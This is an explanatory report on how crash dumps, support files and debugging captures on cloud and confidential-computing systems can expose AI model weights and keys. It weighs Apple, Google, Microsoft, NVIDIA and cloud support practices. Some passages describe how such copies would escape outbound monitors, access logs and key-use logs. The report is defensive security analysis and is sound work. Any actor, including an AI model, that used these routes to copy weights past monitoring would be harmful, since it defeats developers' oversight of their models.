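A vendor that deletes support files promptly leaves less for an intruder to find. The intruder at Okta had access for 19 days. If a vendor deletes every file after 14 days, an intruder with 19 days of access could reach at most 33 days' worth of files, made up of the 14 days' worth already stored and the 19 days' worth that arrive during the break-in. If the vendor keeps files for three years, the intruder could reach more than 1,100 days' worth.

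Deletion would not have helped BeyondTrust, whose file was less than half an hour old. It would better protect text in old support cases, such as tokens that customers had pasted in and forgotten. Each company that received a copy has to delete that copy, so an AI company should ask its cloud provider where the provider forwards support files and how long each recipient keeps them.

### Approval for each case

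Nscale's rule on kernel dumps requires customers to ask before sending the most sensitive file. An AI company could add its own rule that a second engineer must approve any memory image before it leaves the company. That engineer could check whether the vendor needs the whole dump or only the error messages from it.

Vendors can also require approval before their staff open customer files. Okta's service account could view cases across many customers, so one stolen password gave access to the files of 134 of them. If support staff could open a customer's files only while working on that customer's case, and only after the customer agreed, an intruder with one account would get far fewer. The same principle applies to connected software. A chat tool that creates support cases may need permission to add a case, but it has little reason to export all the old ones, which took the intruders only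 three minutes at Cloudflare.

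## Apple, Microsoft and NVIDIA: systems designed to keep memory unreadable

Apple, Microsoft and NVIDIA have tried to keep secrets out of debugging files, whereas cleaning, approving and deleting files deal with secrets already in them. Apple left debugging tools off the servers that run its AI requests. Microsoft moved its signing keys into special hardware and its signing services onto machines with encrypted memory. NVIDIA's confidential computing stops a cloud company from reading the memory of machines it rents out. In all three designs, programs inside the protected machine still have to read their own memory in plain text, so any dump they write is also in plain text unless other software prevents it.

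### Apple's servers without debuggers

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) answers requests from iPhones and other Apple devices when a request needs a larger model than the device can run. Apple promised in its 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, that a server would use a request only to answer it and keep nothing afterwards, even for debugging. Apple designed PCC this way to protect users' requests, but a full dump of a model server's memory could also expose the model's weights.

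Many companies have a policy against looking at customers' data, but Apple wanted a technical barrier that its own staff could not bypass. According to the passage on staff access reproduced in Gruber (2024), the servers have no remote shell, which is the usual tool for typing commands on a distant machine, and no interactive debugger. They cannot enter Developer Mode, and they lack the tools that debugging requires. Apple's code-signing system also blocks unapproved code, so an engineer cannot install a debugger during an emergency.

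Apple still has to know when a server fails, but the servers have no general-purpose logging system and can send only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. A program called splunkloggingd filters the logs to catch data that a programmer included by accident, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

A raw core dump does not fit these rules, because nobody can specify in advance what it will contain. A crash report could fit them if it contained only fixed fields, such as the name of the failed program and the place in its code where it stopped. Apple still supports some debugging. The contents list of its security guide, reproduced on the website ConductAtlas, includes "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities".

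Keeping memory unreadable makes rare faults harder for engineers to diagnose. Suppose a race condition crashes one server in a thousand each week, and the approved log records where the program stopped but not the value that caused the crash. On an ordinary server, an engineer could open the dump and find the value. At Apple, the engineer has to reproduce the fault on a test machine, or add a field to the log, get it through review, release new software and wait for another crash.

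### How outsiders can check Apple's software

Apple publishes the software that runs on PCC servers, along with the source code of some security components, including splunkloggingd. Researchers can run the software on their own Macs in a virtual research environment, and Apple pays rewards to those who report flaws. A researcher could put a dummy secret in a program's memory, crash the program and see whether the secret gets past the log filter. That would test the software but not the servers in Apple's data centres. To link the tested software to those servers, Apple requires each server to prove which software it is running before a user's device sends it data.

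Apple (2026) published a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young on the controls over PCC's provisioning system for the year to April 2026. The audit gives customers some assurance about how Apple runs the service, but it does not replace testing what a crashed program reveals.

### A crash test at Google

Google's comparable service, Private AI Compute, runs its models on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Google states that administrators cannot access the programs that process requests. Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system, and *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), the resulting report, specifically covers crash dumps.

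Google had turned off core dumps in the production versions of the three programs that, according to its documentation, handle raw user data. The reviewers read the configuration files but did not have permission to test the programs, so Google shared a screen, crashed each running program and showed that no core dump appeared.

The crash-investigation tool did show each program's standard error, where the program writes its error messages. If a message quoted a user's request, an engineer could read it there. Google replied that it marks all processing of user data and keeps only the text that programmers wrote into the code in the resulting messages. For example, "Could not read request: find a clinic in Leeds" would become "Could not read request:". Google conceded that this redaction could have bugs, although it runs automated tests to catch them.

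The reviewers also found that two settings in the model server enabled a remote core dump option, even though ordinary core dumps were off. Google said this option collected metadata and did not expose memory contents to its staff. The reviewers had to trust Google's tools and explanations on this point. This matters for weights because the model server handles them.

At the time of the review, Google published only a hash of each program. An outsider could use the hash to detect a new version but not to find out whether that version writes core dumps. Google planned to let outside experts inspect more of the system.

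### Microsoft's signing keys since 2023

After the Storm-0558 theft, Microsoft set out a plan for its signing keys in *Secure Identities*. When Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016, an engineer generated keys from a secure workstation and copied them into encrypted storage. Under the plan, software would do both steps without anyone handling a key. Microsoft would also store the keys in hardware security modules and run the signing services in confidential virtual machines.

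A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. The physical machine that runs it, called the host, can normally read all its memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key the host cannot obtain, and decrypts data only for programs inside the virtual machine.

By September 2024 Microsoft was storing the signing keys for both consumer and work accounts in HSMs and a protected area of Windows, and replacing them automatically. In April 2025 it reported that the consumer signing service was running in confidential virtual machines and that the service for work accounts was moving to them. In November 2025 it reported that the move for work accounts was about 95 per cent complete, and in June 2026 its progress page still listed that report as the latest. If the machines in the remaining 5 per cent use the same keys as the others, a dump from just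 one of them could expose a key that all the machines rely on.

Microsoft found no crash dump containing the stolen key, so a dump is only a suspected route for the theft. The table shows which part of that route each measure would block.

| Measure | What it would block | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic creation and installation of keys | An engineer copying a key by hand | Copies that software makes |
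| Signing inside the HSM | The key entering the server's memory | Misuse of the signing service to forge tokens |
| Confidential virtual machine | A readable dump made by the host | A dump made inside the machine |
| No automatic crash dumps or backups | A crash creating a file with the key | A dump that someone makes on purpose |
| Isolation of the signing environment | The file moving to the corporate network | Theft inside the signing environment |
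| New keys at least every four weeks | Use of a key stolen two years earlier | Use of a recently stolen key |

These measures reduce what an intruder can find after taking over an engineer's account, but they don't prevent the takeover. If Microsoft had replaced the key every four weeks, it would have changed it about 27 times between the crash in April 2021 and the first known break-ins in May 2023.

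How much the HSMs help depends on where the signing happens. If an HSM computes every signature internally, no dump of the server can contain the key. But some cloud HSM services can also release a key into the memory of a confidential virtual machine that passes a security check. Microsoft's plan describes the HSMs mainly as storage and relies on confidential computing to protect keys "in use", which suggests that some signing might happen outside the HSMs. If so, a dump made inside a signing machine could still contain a key, and the ban on automatic dumps would be essential.

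Microsoft did not say in its public summaries of April and November 2025 whether that ban is in force, or whether automatic replacement has reached the four-week target. It is also dividing its keys more finely so that each works for fewer purposes, and has done this for many key types.

### How a GPU joins a confidential virtual machine

The main processor does not encrypt a GPU's memory. NVIDIA added confidential computing to its Hopper generation of GPUs and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the GPU feature requires a confidential virtual machine on a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, which are technologies for isolating such machines.

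Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the start-up sequence. With the release of a model key added, it works as follows:

1. The host starts the confidential virtual machine and gives it direct use of a GPU.
2. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret session key with the GPU's firmware.
3. The hardware produces signed reports of what it is and what software it is running. This is called attestation.
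4. A key-release service compares the reports with values that the model's owner has approved. If they match, it sends the decryption key for the weights.
5. Software in the virtual machine decrypts the weights. The driver encrypts them again with the session key and places them in a bounce buffer, an area of main memory that the host can read.
6. The GPU copies the encrypted data from the buffer and decrypts it into its own memory.

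With this arrangement, the host's administrator should not be able to read the virtual machine's memory, the decryption key or the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also lists protection against ordinary debugging tools attached from outside. The host can still cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the machine.

The GPU also restricts the access that hardware technicians normally use. It disables JTAG, a connection for debugging chips, and gives only basic health information to the server's management controller, which NVIDIA's support tools use to collect data. These restrictions make a support file less likely to carry secrets to a vendor, but they also leave the vendor with less evidence about a hardware fault.

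NVIDIA's GPU Confidential Computing leaves some information readable. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* is an independent analysis whose findings went to NVIDIA before publication. The 2026 slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describe one of the problems. The driver sends commands to a small control processor on the GPU through queues in shared memory. It encrypts the commands but not the data that organises the queues. The researchers found this data by searching memory for a location that contained its own address, since the data includes a table of addresses that begins with the table's own address. They didn't obtain model weights this way, but an attacker could use the data to learn how the driver and GPU communicate.

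### Is GPU memory encrypted?

NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs do not encrypt their high-bandwidth memory, which holds the weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, says confidential computing encrypts the main processor's memory, the connection between processor and GPU and, from Blackwell on, the links between GPUs, but leaves the high-bandwidth memory in plain text. Jain and colleagues say the same of Hopper and Blackwell. The hardware controls who may read that memory, but anyone who got past those controls could read the weights.

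Such an attacker might exploit a flaw in the GPU's firmware or attach probes to the hardware. Probing would be difficult because the memory is in the same package as the GPU chip, but NVIDIA does not claim to stop sophisticated physical attacks. Jain and colleagues propose scrambling the memory layout to make data captured this way harder to use.

Jain and colleagues argue that encrypting GPU memory would slow the GPU too much, because the GPU reads the weights constantly. But according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), at least one card, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, encrypts data travelling between the GPU and its external memory chips. That memory is much slower than the memory on NVIDIA's largest GPUs, so encryption may still be impractical on those.

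Models that need several GPUs also send data over the links between them, and the mode that gives eight Hopper GPUs to one confidential virtual machine does not encrypt that data. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe an eight-GPU Blackwell mode that does, but release notes from the same month still listed a temporary limit of one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now advertises the feature for an entire rack of its newer Vera Rubin GPUs.

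### Debugging in production mode and developer mode

NVIDIA's GPUs have a production mode, CC-On, and a developer mode, CC-DevTools. Confidential computing can also be off. The three settings affect debugging as follows:

| | Off | CC-On | CC-DevTools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance-analysis tools | Work | Blocked | Work |
| NVIDIA's GPU debugger | Works | Not listed as supported | Supported since CUDA 12.2 |
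| GPU core dumps | Available if turned on | Not documented | Probably available |
| Full attestation | Not applicable | Can pass | Fails |

In CC-On, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, firewalls on the GPU block analysis tools, according to the company's operations guide (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA also turns off the counters that measure the GPU's work, because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. In its debugger manual, NVIDIA mentions support for confidential computing only in developer mode.

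NVIDIA does not appear to have stated publicly whether the driver writes GPU core dumps in CC-On. The block on other debugging tools suggests it might not, but the driver runs inside the protected machine and can already copy data out of the GPU for ordinary programs. An operator should test this by loading dummy weights, turning on GPU core dumps, triggering an illegal memory access and checking whether a file appears. Even if none does, the model server can copy its own weights back to main memory and write them to disk. Confidential mode removes one cause of unexpected dumps, because it does not support the Multi-Process Service, through which one program's fault can spread to others on the same GPU.

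NVIDIA's descriptions of developer mode differ. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the encrypted paths stay on and the counters become available, while an NVIDIA article describes the mode as having "security protections disabled". An operator should assume that developer mode is unsafe for real weights.

Attestation is supposed to keep real weights off GPUs running in developer mode. The attestation report for such a GPU shows the mode, so the check fails and a properly configured service withholds the decryption key. An operator who skips the check may get no other warning. In production mode, the driver accepts no work until someone marks the GPU as ready, normally after attestation, but a GPU in developer mode is already marked ready when it starts.

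Google Cloud similarly offers separate debug and production versions of Confidential Space, its service for running programs on confidential virtual machines. The debug version keeps the machine running after the program ends and allows remote login. Google tells customers to switch to the production version before they process sensitive data. This approach works for faults that engineers can reproduce with test data, but not for faults that occur only with the real weights.

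### Performance costs

Most of the extra work in confidential mode comes from encrypting data as it moves, so a model server that loads its weights once and then calculates for hours should lose little speed. Tinfoil found that calculations ran at almost full speed once the data had reached the GPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* puts performance at 98 per cent of the unprotected level. At that rate, an operator would need about 1,020 GPUs in confidential mode to match the output of 1,000 unprotected ones.

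Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies that found 10 to 20 per cent more latency, the time a user waits. An answer that took 5 seconds would take 5.5 to 6. Both sets of figures can be right, since latency and total output are different measurements and the results depend on the model, the hardware and how much data moves. Both sources also have an interest in the matter, since NVIDIA sells the feature, and Jain and colleagues built a defence that works without it. They write that most AI requests still run without confidential computing.

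Cloud companies routinely save virtual machines or move them between hosts while they are running, and both are harder when the host cannot read the memory.

### Two dumps of the same machine

Suppose a model server runs in a confidential virtual machine with one GPU, and the decryption key for the weights is still in main memory. The host's administrator copies all the main memory assigned to the virtual machine. Then the model server crashes, and the guest, the copy of Linux inside the virtual machine, writes a core dump.

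| Data | Host-made dump | Guest-made core dump |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption key | Encrypted or missing | Readable |
| Users' requests in main memory | Encrypted or missing | Readable |
| Weights waiting in the bounce buffer | Encrypted | Probably not included |
| Data that organises the GPU's command queues | Readable | Probably not included |
| Weights in GPU memory | Not included | Not included; a GPU core dump could contain them |

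If the key begins with the bytes 7A 10 C4, the host's file might have E3 5B 09 at that position, while the guest's file has 7A 10 C4. The encryption worked both times. The processor does not decrypt the virtual machine's memory when the host reads it, but does when Linux inside the virtual machine reads the same memory to write a core dump, just as it does whenever the model server uses the key.

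The guest usually saves the core dump to a disk that the host provides. Unless the guest encrypts that disk, the host's administrator can open the dump and read a key that they could not read in the guest's memory. Encryption protects the key from the host only until someone copies the file elsewhere or attaches it to a support case.

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023) discusses debugging for a customer who has their own trusted computer, separate from the untrusted host. If the guest encrypts its dumps, that computer is the right place to keep the private key and read the dumps.

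An operator who tests this with a dummy key should search both dumps, because searching only the host's file would find nothing and could give false confidence. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that debugging features such as breakpoints and traces are disabled inside a protected environment, but Linux can write a core dump without them.

The same limit applies to Microsoft's signing machines if they have keys in memory, and to Apple's servers, which must decrypt a request to answer it. Apple deals with it by restricting what its software can send out. NVIDIA leaves such restrictions to its customers. Its threat model excludes faulty code inside the virtual machine and applications that log users' data. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* makes the model provider responsible for keeping secrets out of debug traces.

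### Releasing the key only if dumps are off

Attestation can help enforce the settings that prevent guest-made dumps. The model's owner can prepare a version of the virtual machine's software with Linux core dumps turned off and GPU memory excluded from any GPU core dump, then approve only that version. If an engineer at the cloud company changes the software to turn dumps on, its measurement changes and the key-release service withholds the key. NVIDIA recommends the same approach for emergencies. The cloud company may restart or replace a failed machine, but a machine with altered software gets no production keys until someone reviews and approves the change.

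This works only for settings that the measurement covers. It might not cover an environment variable that turns GPU core dumps back on at launch, so the owner should include launch settings in the measurement too.

It also cannot stop an intruder who takes over the model server through a flaw in its code. The approved software would still be running, and the intruder could read the key or the weights directly from its memory.

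### Apple's software on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would run some PCC requests on Google Cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with confidential computing. Apple keeps control of the PCC software. Confidential computing protects against dumps made by the host, while Apple limits what software inside the machine can reveal.

According to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple supplements confidential computing by also applying its rules on staff access and published software to the host's firmware and operating system. It does this because an attacker who controls the host might learn what is in a protected machine through side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing. Components that could leak users' data must also prove their identity through hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a flaw in one vendor's attestation should not be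 enough to defeat the check.

Apple also keeps the keys separate from the software that answers requests, in a different confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. If a malformed request crashes the model server, even a complete dump of the server's virtual machine should not contain those keys. The server's memory still contains users' requests while it works on them, so Apple replaces the shared model-running software after a short time to limit how much old data can build up.

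Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview over the summer of 2026. It promised to publish the software and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode.

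## Frontier weights on a partner's cloud: who can copy the memory and who would know

Apple wrote its own software and access rules for the Google machines that run its requests. A developer that runs a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on a partner's cloud may have to accept the partner's repair and support rules instead. Those rules affect who can copy the memory that holds the model's weights and whether the developer would find out.

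### A constructed deployment

This section uses a hypothetical deployment. A developer serves a model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, from a cloud company's machines, which have eight GPUs each. The encrypted weight file is in cloud storage, and a key-management service holds the decryption key. When a model server starts, a program called the loader requests the key, decrypts the weights and puts about 125 gigabytes of them on each GPU.

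At first the developer rents virtual machines and runs the loader and the model server on them. Later the cloud company runs both as part of its own model service, and customers send requests to the cloud company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI services as examples.

Neither arrangement uses confidential computing, so the host can read the virtual machines' memory. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes an AI developer's encrypted model service, and *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential model servers, both warn of this. Cloud companies limit this access with software and internal rules.

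### Captures on rented machines

The table shows who controls each kind of capture while the developer runs the servers.

| Capture | Who can start it | Where the file lands | Who logs it | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process dump | The developer's engineers, or a crash | The virtual machine's disk | The developer | The file, and any copying it has chosen to log |
| Guest kernel dump | The developer's engineers, or a crash of the guest | The virtual machine's disk | The developer | The file, and any copying it has chosen to log |
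| Host dump | Azure: an automatic repair system. AWS: nobody can read a virtual machine's memory, according to the company. Google: not stated | Azure: the host, then an analysis service. Others: not stated | The cloud company | No documented notice |
| GPU core dump | The developer's engineers, or a GPU fault if dumps are on | The server's working folder or shared storage | The developer | The file, and the storage log if it is on |
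| Snapshot | The developer's restart software | Shared storage | The developer | The file, and the storage log if it is on |
| Support file | The developer's engineers, or a cloud support engineer with access | The cloud company's support system | The developer until the upload, then the cloud company | Some access by support staff, but no documented record of forwarded copies |

The developer controls most of these captures, so most mistakes would be its own. One exception is an agent, a control program that the cloud company installs inside the virtual machine. If the agent has administrator rights, the cloud company's staff could use it to start a process dump from inside the virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest leaving such agents out.

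A guest kernel dump can also leave the developer's control through a support case. For Windows machines, Microsoft tells the customer to back up the virtual machine's disk, attach the disk to a second machine and find the dump there. If the disk is encrypted, the customer has to turn off the encryption first. By the time the dump reaches Microsoft, there may be copies on the original disk, in the backup and in the support system, so deleting the file from the original disk may leave the other two.

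### Who can read memory from the host

Amazon makes the strongest promise. AWS, its cloud business, states that nobody can log in to the hosts of its Nitro system, which runs its virtual machines, or read those machines' memory. Maintenance staff can use only a small set of logged and audited commands, none of which give access to customers' data. AWSInsider (2024) reports that AWS extended the promise to data that customers send to GPUs and to Amazon's own AI chips. Slides from AWS (2026) add that the hosts have no interactive debugging interface and that the company's Service Terms include the restrictions on operators. A customer who discovered that AWS had broken the promise could therefore claim breach of contract.

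Microsoft's Azure automatically collects memory from its hosts. When its repair system detects a fault, it makes a kernel dump of the running host, and an agent uploads the file to an analysis service, according to *Kernel Dump based Online Repair* (vaybhav_shaw, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog. The feature runs in every Azure region. The post does not mention whether a dump can include guests' memory, how long the service keeps the dump, or whether customers are notified.

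A kernel dump normally leaves out most of other programs' memory. Microsoft's goal of identifying a fault within three minutes also suggests that these dumps are fairly small, because the host would have to send about 5.6 gigabytes a second to copy a terabyte of memory in that time. But even a small dump could include data that the host was moving to or from a guest's disk or network. A decryption key is small enough to be in that data, although a properly encrypted connection to the key-management service should keep it unreadable there.

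According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, Nitro components never start an outbound connection in production, so they should not upload a dump on their own. AWS's page on operator access does not describe what a host saves when its own software fails, and Google's pages on staff access to customers' data do not describe host dumps.

Customers can hardly check any of this themselves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the same point about restrictions on operators in general, though they note that the security company NCC Group reviewed AWS's claims in 2023. That review can't cover later changes. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* also cites continuous audits and certifications, but an audit is useful evidence about dumps only if the auditor looked for them.

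### Support access and its exceptions

Microsoft and Google let customers approve some access by support staff. Under Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, an engineer who cannot solve a problem with the standard tools requests temporary access. If the work requires the customer's data, someone at the customer has to approve the request, which expires after four days without an answer. Microsoft says the audit log records the request and the decision, but doesn't mention a record of the files an engineer copies after approval.

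Lockbox has exceptions for emergencies, legal demands and accidental exposure. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses the company's products for its customers, also warns about the emergency and legal exceptions. The exception for accidental exposure matters more for dumps. Microsoft's example is a network team that accidentally captures customers' data while recording traffic to investigate a fault. A host dump made for the same purpose could fit this exception.

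Google gives customers a log of its employees' access to their data. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency*, each entry includes the affected resource, the time, the reason and the employee's location and job category. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency documentation* describes a separate feature, Access Approval, that lets customers refuse access.

According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, the Access Transparency log omits access by Google's standard automated systems, and Google relies on reviews of those systems' code instead. If an automated program collected a dump, the customer might see no entry until an employee opened the file. Even then there might be no entry, because the log covers content that the customer uploaded to a supported service, and Google's page does not state whether that includes a dump made from such content.

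### When the cloud company runs the model

Once the model moves into the cloud company's own service, the cloud company also takes over the captures that the developer used to control. The table shows who could then start each capture and where the file might go.

| Capture | Who can start it | Where the file might land |
|---|---|---|
| Process dump or guest kernel dump | The cloud company's service team, or a crash | The service's crash-collection system |
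| Host dump | The same systems as on rented machines | The same places as on rented machines |
| GPU core dump | A service engineer who changes the launch settings | Storage that the service team shares |
| Snapshot | The service's restart software | Storage that other model servers can reach |
| Support file | A service engineer who reports a hardware fault | The support system of the server maker or NVIDIA |

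For every row of the table, the cloud company or one of its suppliers keeps the log. The developer may see only an outage unless the contract entitles it to more.

Promises about operator access also give less protection in this arrangement. AWS keeps its staff out of the virtual machines its customers run, but whoever runs a virtual machine can normally let their own staff into it. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises customers with very sensitive data to build machines that exclude even those staff. In a model service, the staff to exclude are the cloud company's service team, so the developer has to ask whether the cloud company has followed that advice for its own service.

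Lockbox and Access Transparency have a similar gap because both protect the customer whose account contains the data. Microsoft lists its OpenAI service as covered by Lockbox, but the owner of the customer's subscription approves access requests. The developer that supplied the model may not own any account involved, so it might receive neither a request nor a log entry when someone opens a dump of the server.

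### A GPU dump on shared storage

Suppose the model server in the cloud company's service fails several times a week with an illegal memory access. A service engineer sets an environment variable to turn on GPU core dumps and sends them to shared storage so they survive container restarts. The engineer doesn't know about the flags that leave memory out of the dumps. At the next fault, the driver writes 125 gigabytes of weights to a folder that several teams can read.

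The change to the launch settings gives the earliest warning, but it shows only that dumps are turned on. The first record of the dump itself would be the storage system's entry for a new file of at least 125 gigabytes. Both records belong to the cloud company. The developer might notice that a server had restarted, but servers restart for many harmless reasons.

The developer could get its own record of dumps if it supplied the server software. NVIDIA's driver can run a function chosen by the program when a dump begins, so the software could notify the developer before the driver collects any data. The cloud company would have to let that message leave its network.

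On rented machines, the same mistake would leave traces in the developer's own deployment records and storage log, but someone at the developer would still have to read them to notice it.

### A key in the loader's core dump

In the second failure, the loader crashes after receiving the decryption key but before erasing it, and Linux saves a core dump that contains the key. The first record is the crash handler's entry in the guest's system log. That log belongs to the developer on a rented machine and to the cloud company in the model service.

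The entry shows that the loader crashed and left a dump, but not whether the file contained the key, so whoever reads the entry has to know what the loader handles. A simple rule would be to assume that every dump of the loader has exposed the key.

The theft of the key is harder to detect than the dump. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key-management service to decrypt weights, so that unauthorised requests stand out. In a common arrangement, that service uses a master key to decrypt a second key, which encrypts the weights. The loader receives the second key, which then ends up in the dump. A thief who has it can decrypt the weights on another computer without contacting the service, so the log would show only the loader's legitimate request. Google's Key Access Justifications attach a reason to each request for a key held outside Google, but they would not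 reveal the theft either, because the thief makes no request.

A thief who has taken the key from a dump still needs the encrypted weight file, so the next useful record is the storage log showing its download. The developer owns that log if the file is in its account. But the thief may have copied the file months earlier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers may steal encrypted weights and wait for a way to decrypt them. In that case, the only new record may be of someone reading the dump.

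### Copies that avoid the cluster's outbound monitor

A developer may try to catch stolen weights by watching traffic where the serving cluster connects to the internet. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, proposes a strict version of this in its report on securing model weights. Researchers could run any code on a protected server if its total output stayed low, for example below 1 per cent of the size of the weights each year, or 400 kilobytes an hour. At 400 kilobytes an hour, one GPU's share of the weights would take more than 35 years to leave:

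125,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 400,000 bytes per hour = 312,500 hours ≈ 36 years

The limit works only if every exit has one. In the first failure, the model server writes the dump over the storage network inside the data centre. That network has to carry a terabyte whenever a server loads the model, so a 125-gigabyte file would not look unusual, and a strict limit would stop the service from working. Weeks later, an engineer may copy the dump from shared storage to a workstation or a supplier. The monitor at the serving cluster does not detect this transfer because the transfer starts outside the cluster.

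A host dump also avoids the monitor, because the host can send the file over its own management network, where software inside the guest can't see the traffic. Jain and colleagues used an earlier attack that takes GPU memory through a modified driver on a machine outside the serving system, without running code on the model server or interrupting it. A monitor on the server's internet traffic wouldn't detect that attack either.

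Even where a monitor covers the maintenance channel, its owner may have configured it to ignore large uploads to the crash-analysis service because they are part of normal repairs. An attacker could exploit this by causing a fault. RAND warns that attackers may deliberately disrupt an important service, expecting staff to bypass defences while repairing it. It gives the example of staff connecting debugging devices to a system that should stay isolated.

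And none of these limits would stop the key. Its 32 bytes would fit within even RAND's hourly allowance 12,500 times.

A better check is for the server to record each dump it starts and the storage system to record each one it receives, and for someone to compare the two lists with the records of copies and deletions. If the server started 12 dumps in a month and the storage system received 11, someone has to find the missing one. This check can't catch a dump that the server didn't start, such as a host dump, so the cloud company would need a similar list for its hosts.

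### What published guidance asks for

RAND's report describes 38 ways to steal weights and sets out five levels of security. Crash dumps are not on the list, but a full GPU core dump fits the closest entry, which covers extra copies with weaker protection than the main one, such as leftover files from training or a researcher's temporary copy.

Several of RAND's measures would therefore apply to dumps, though RAND did not write them for that purpose. At its second level, an organisation either prevents unapproved copies of the weights or regularly searches its network for them. At the third, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy, and no third-party service may have access to the weights. That last rule is hard to reconcile with a model service run by a cloud company. RAND also notes that popular debugging software breaks the third-level rules by giving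 full access to the weights. At the fifth and highest level, security comes before availability, so staff may not connect outside devices to an isolated network even to debug a critical failure.

In 2024 several AI developers had policies for matching security to a model's risks. RAND found that these policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures, and offered its security levels as a rough blueprint.

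In a 2025 guide, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic list memory dumps among the debugging features that could bypass the protected boundary around a GPU, and they want those features disabled while the model runs. They also warn against releasing keys to a machine in debug mode, since anyone who can decrypt weights there can probably decrypt them outside the protected environment too. They require that the approved software not leak weights, but they don't discuss the core dumps it may write when it crashes, or how long to keep dumps.

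*OpenPcc* is an open design that uses confidential computing, and Cohere offers a service based on the same technology. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives about a 70 per cent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such systems by mid-2027. It argues that stealing the weights would then require breaking the same protections that secure users' requests. That holds for host dumps, but not for a readable dump that the protected software writes itself.

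### Known thefts of weights

No publicly known theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have used a crash dump or diagnostic file. RAND counts one leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. Both models leaked after the companies had shared the weights with outsiders, so nobody needed to copy them from memory.

The lack of a public case is only moderate evidence that such thefts are rare. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state-run attacks they knew of had never become public. In the hypothetical deployment, the cloud company owns most of the records that would reveal a theft, but it might not recognise a large file as someone else's model.

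### Terms and tests that would give a developer evidence

A developer can ask for records in the contract. These terms would cover the main gaps in the two tables of captures:

| Term | What the developer would learn |
|---|---|
| Prompt notice of every dump on a machine that holds its weights, including host dumps | That a file exists, and when and why someone or something made it |
| Access logs for the places where dumps land, kept for years | Who opened or copied each file |
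| The developer's approval before anyone opens a dump that may contain weights or keys | Who wants the file and for what purpose |
| A list of suppliers that receive support files, with deletion dates | How many copies exist outside the cloud company |
| A key-management service under the developer's control | Every request for the key, though not the theft of a key already in memory |

The logs have to last for years because an intruder may go unnoticed for that long, as happened when Microsoft lost its signing key.

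Attestation, which AWS offers for its virtual machines, can support some of these terms by proving that a server is running the approved software with dumps turned off. The proof doesn't cover the cloud company's crash-analysis service or its support system.

Those systems need a practical test. The developer could supply a dummy model of the same size, with random weights and a dummy key. The cloud company would then crash the loader, cause an illegal memory access on a GPU, trigger its normal host repair and send a support file through the usual steps. An independent auditor would search everywhere the files landed for the dummy key and blocks of the dummy weights, then check for any files missing from the logs. The cloud company should repeat the test after major software changes.

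RAND also suggests that developers plant a fake copy of the weights where no employee should look, so that any attempt to open it raises an alarm. In the model service, the decoy could be a fake GPU core dump in the shared storage. At its fourth security level, RAND calls for staged attempts to steal the weights. A tester could try to get a dump out through the maintenance channel alone, and the developer could measure how long it took for anyone to report the attempt to it.

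### Why a cloud company might refuse

Automatic dumps shorten outages, so cloud companies have a strong reason to keep them. According to vaybhav_shaw, Azure could previously take up to 26 minutes to decide to move a customer off a faulty host, and the new system is meant to cut this by 23 minutes. Some Azure zones run nearly a million virtual machines, so nobody could approve each dump by hand. Telling the developer after a dump would take much less time than getting approval first. The developer could also accept automatic analysis and require approval only before a person opens the file.

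A cloud company may also object that a host dump or its logs could expose information about other customers. This is a good reason not to give the developer the dump, but a weaker reason for refusing to say that it exists. The objection also applies less to large models because, as Jain and colleagues note, they usually occupy whole machines, so the host may have no other customer's workload on it.

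The two companies will find it harder to agree on who controls the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the cloud company runs the key-management service, it can technically use the key. If the developer runs it, the cloud company's service depends on the developer's system and on the network between them. If the key-management service went down, running model servers would continue, but none could restart until it was back. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that such a service is hard to build securely. A developer without that expertise might replace a small risk of misuse by the cloud company with a larger risk of its own mistakes.

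No contract can guarantee that a cloud company will notify a developer every time someone accesses the developer's data. Google's log omits any access that the law forbids Google to disclose, and Microsoft's approval process does not apply to legal demands. A developer that wants protection against a secret government order therefore has to make the weights unreadable to the cloud company.
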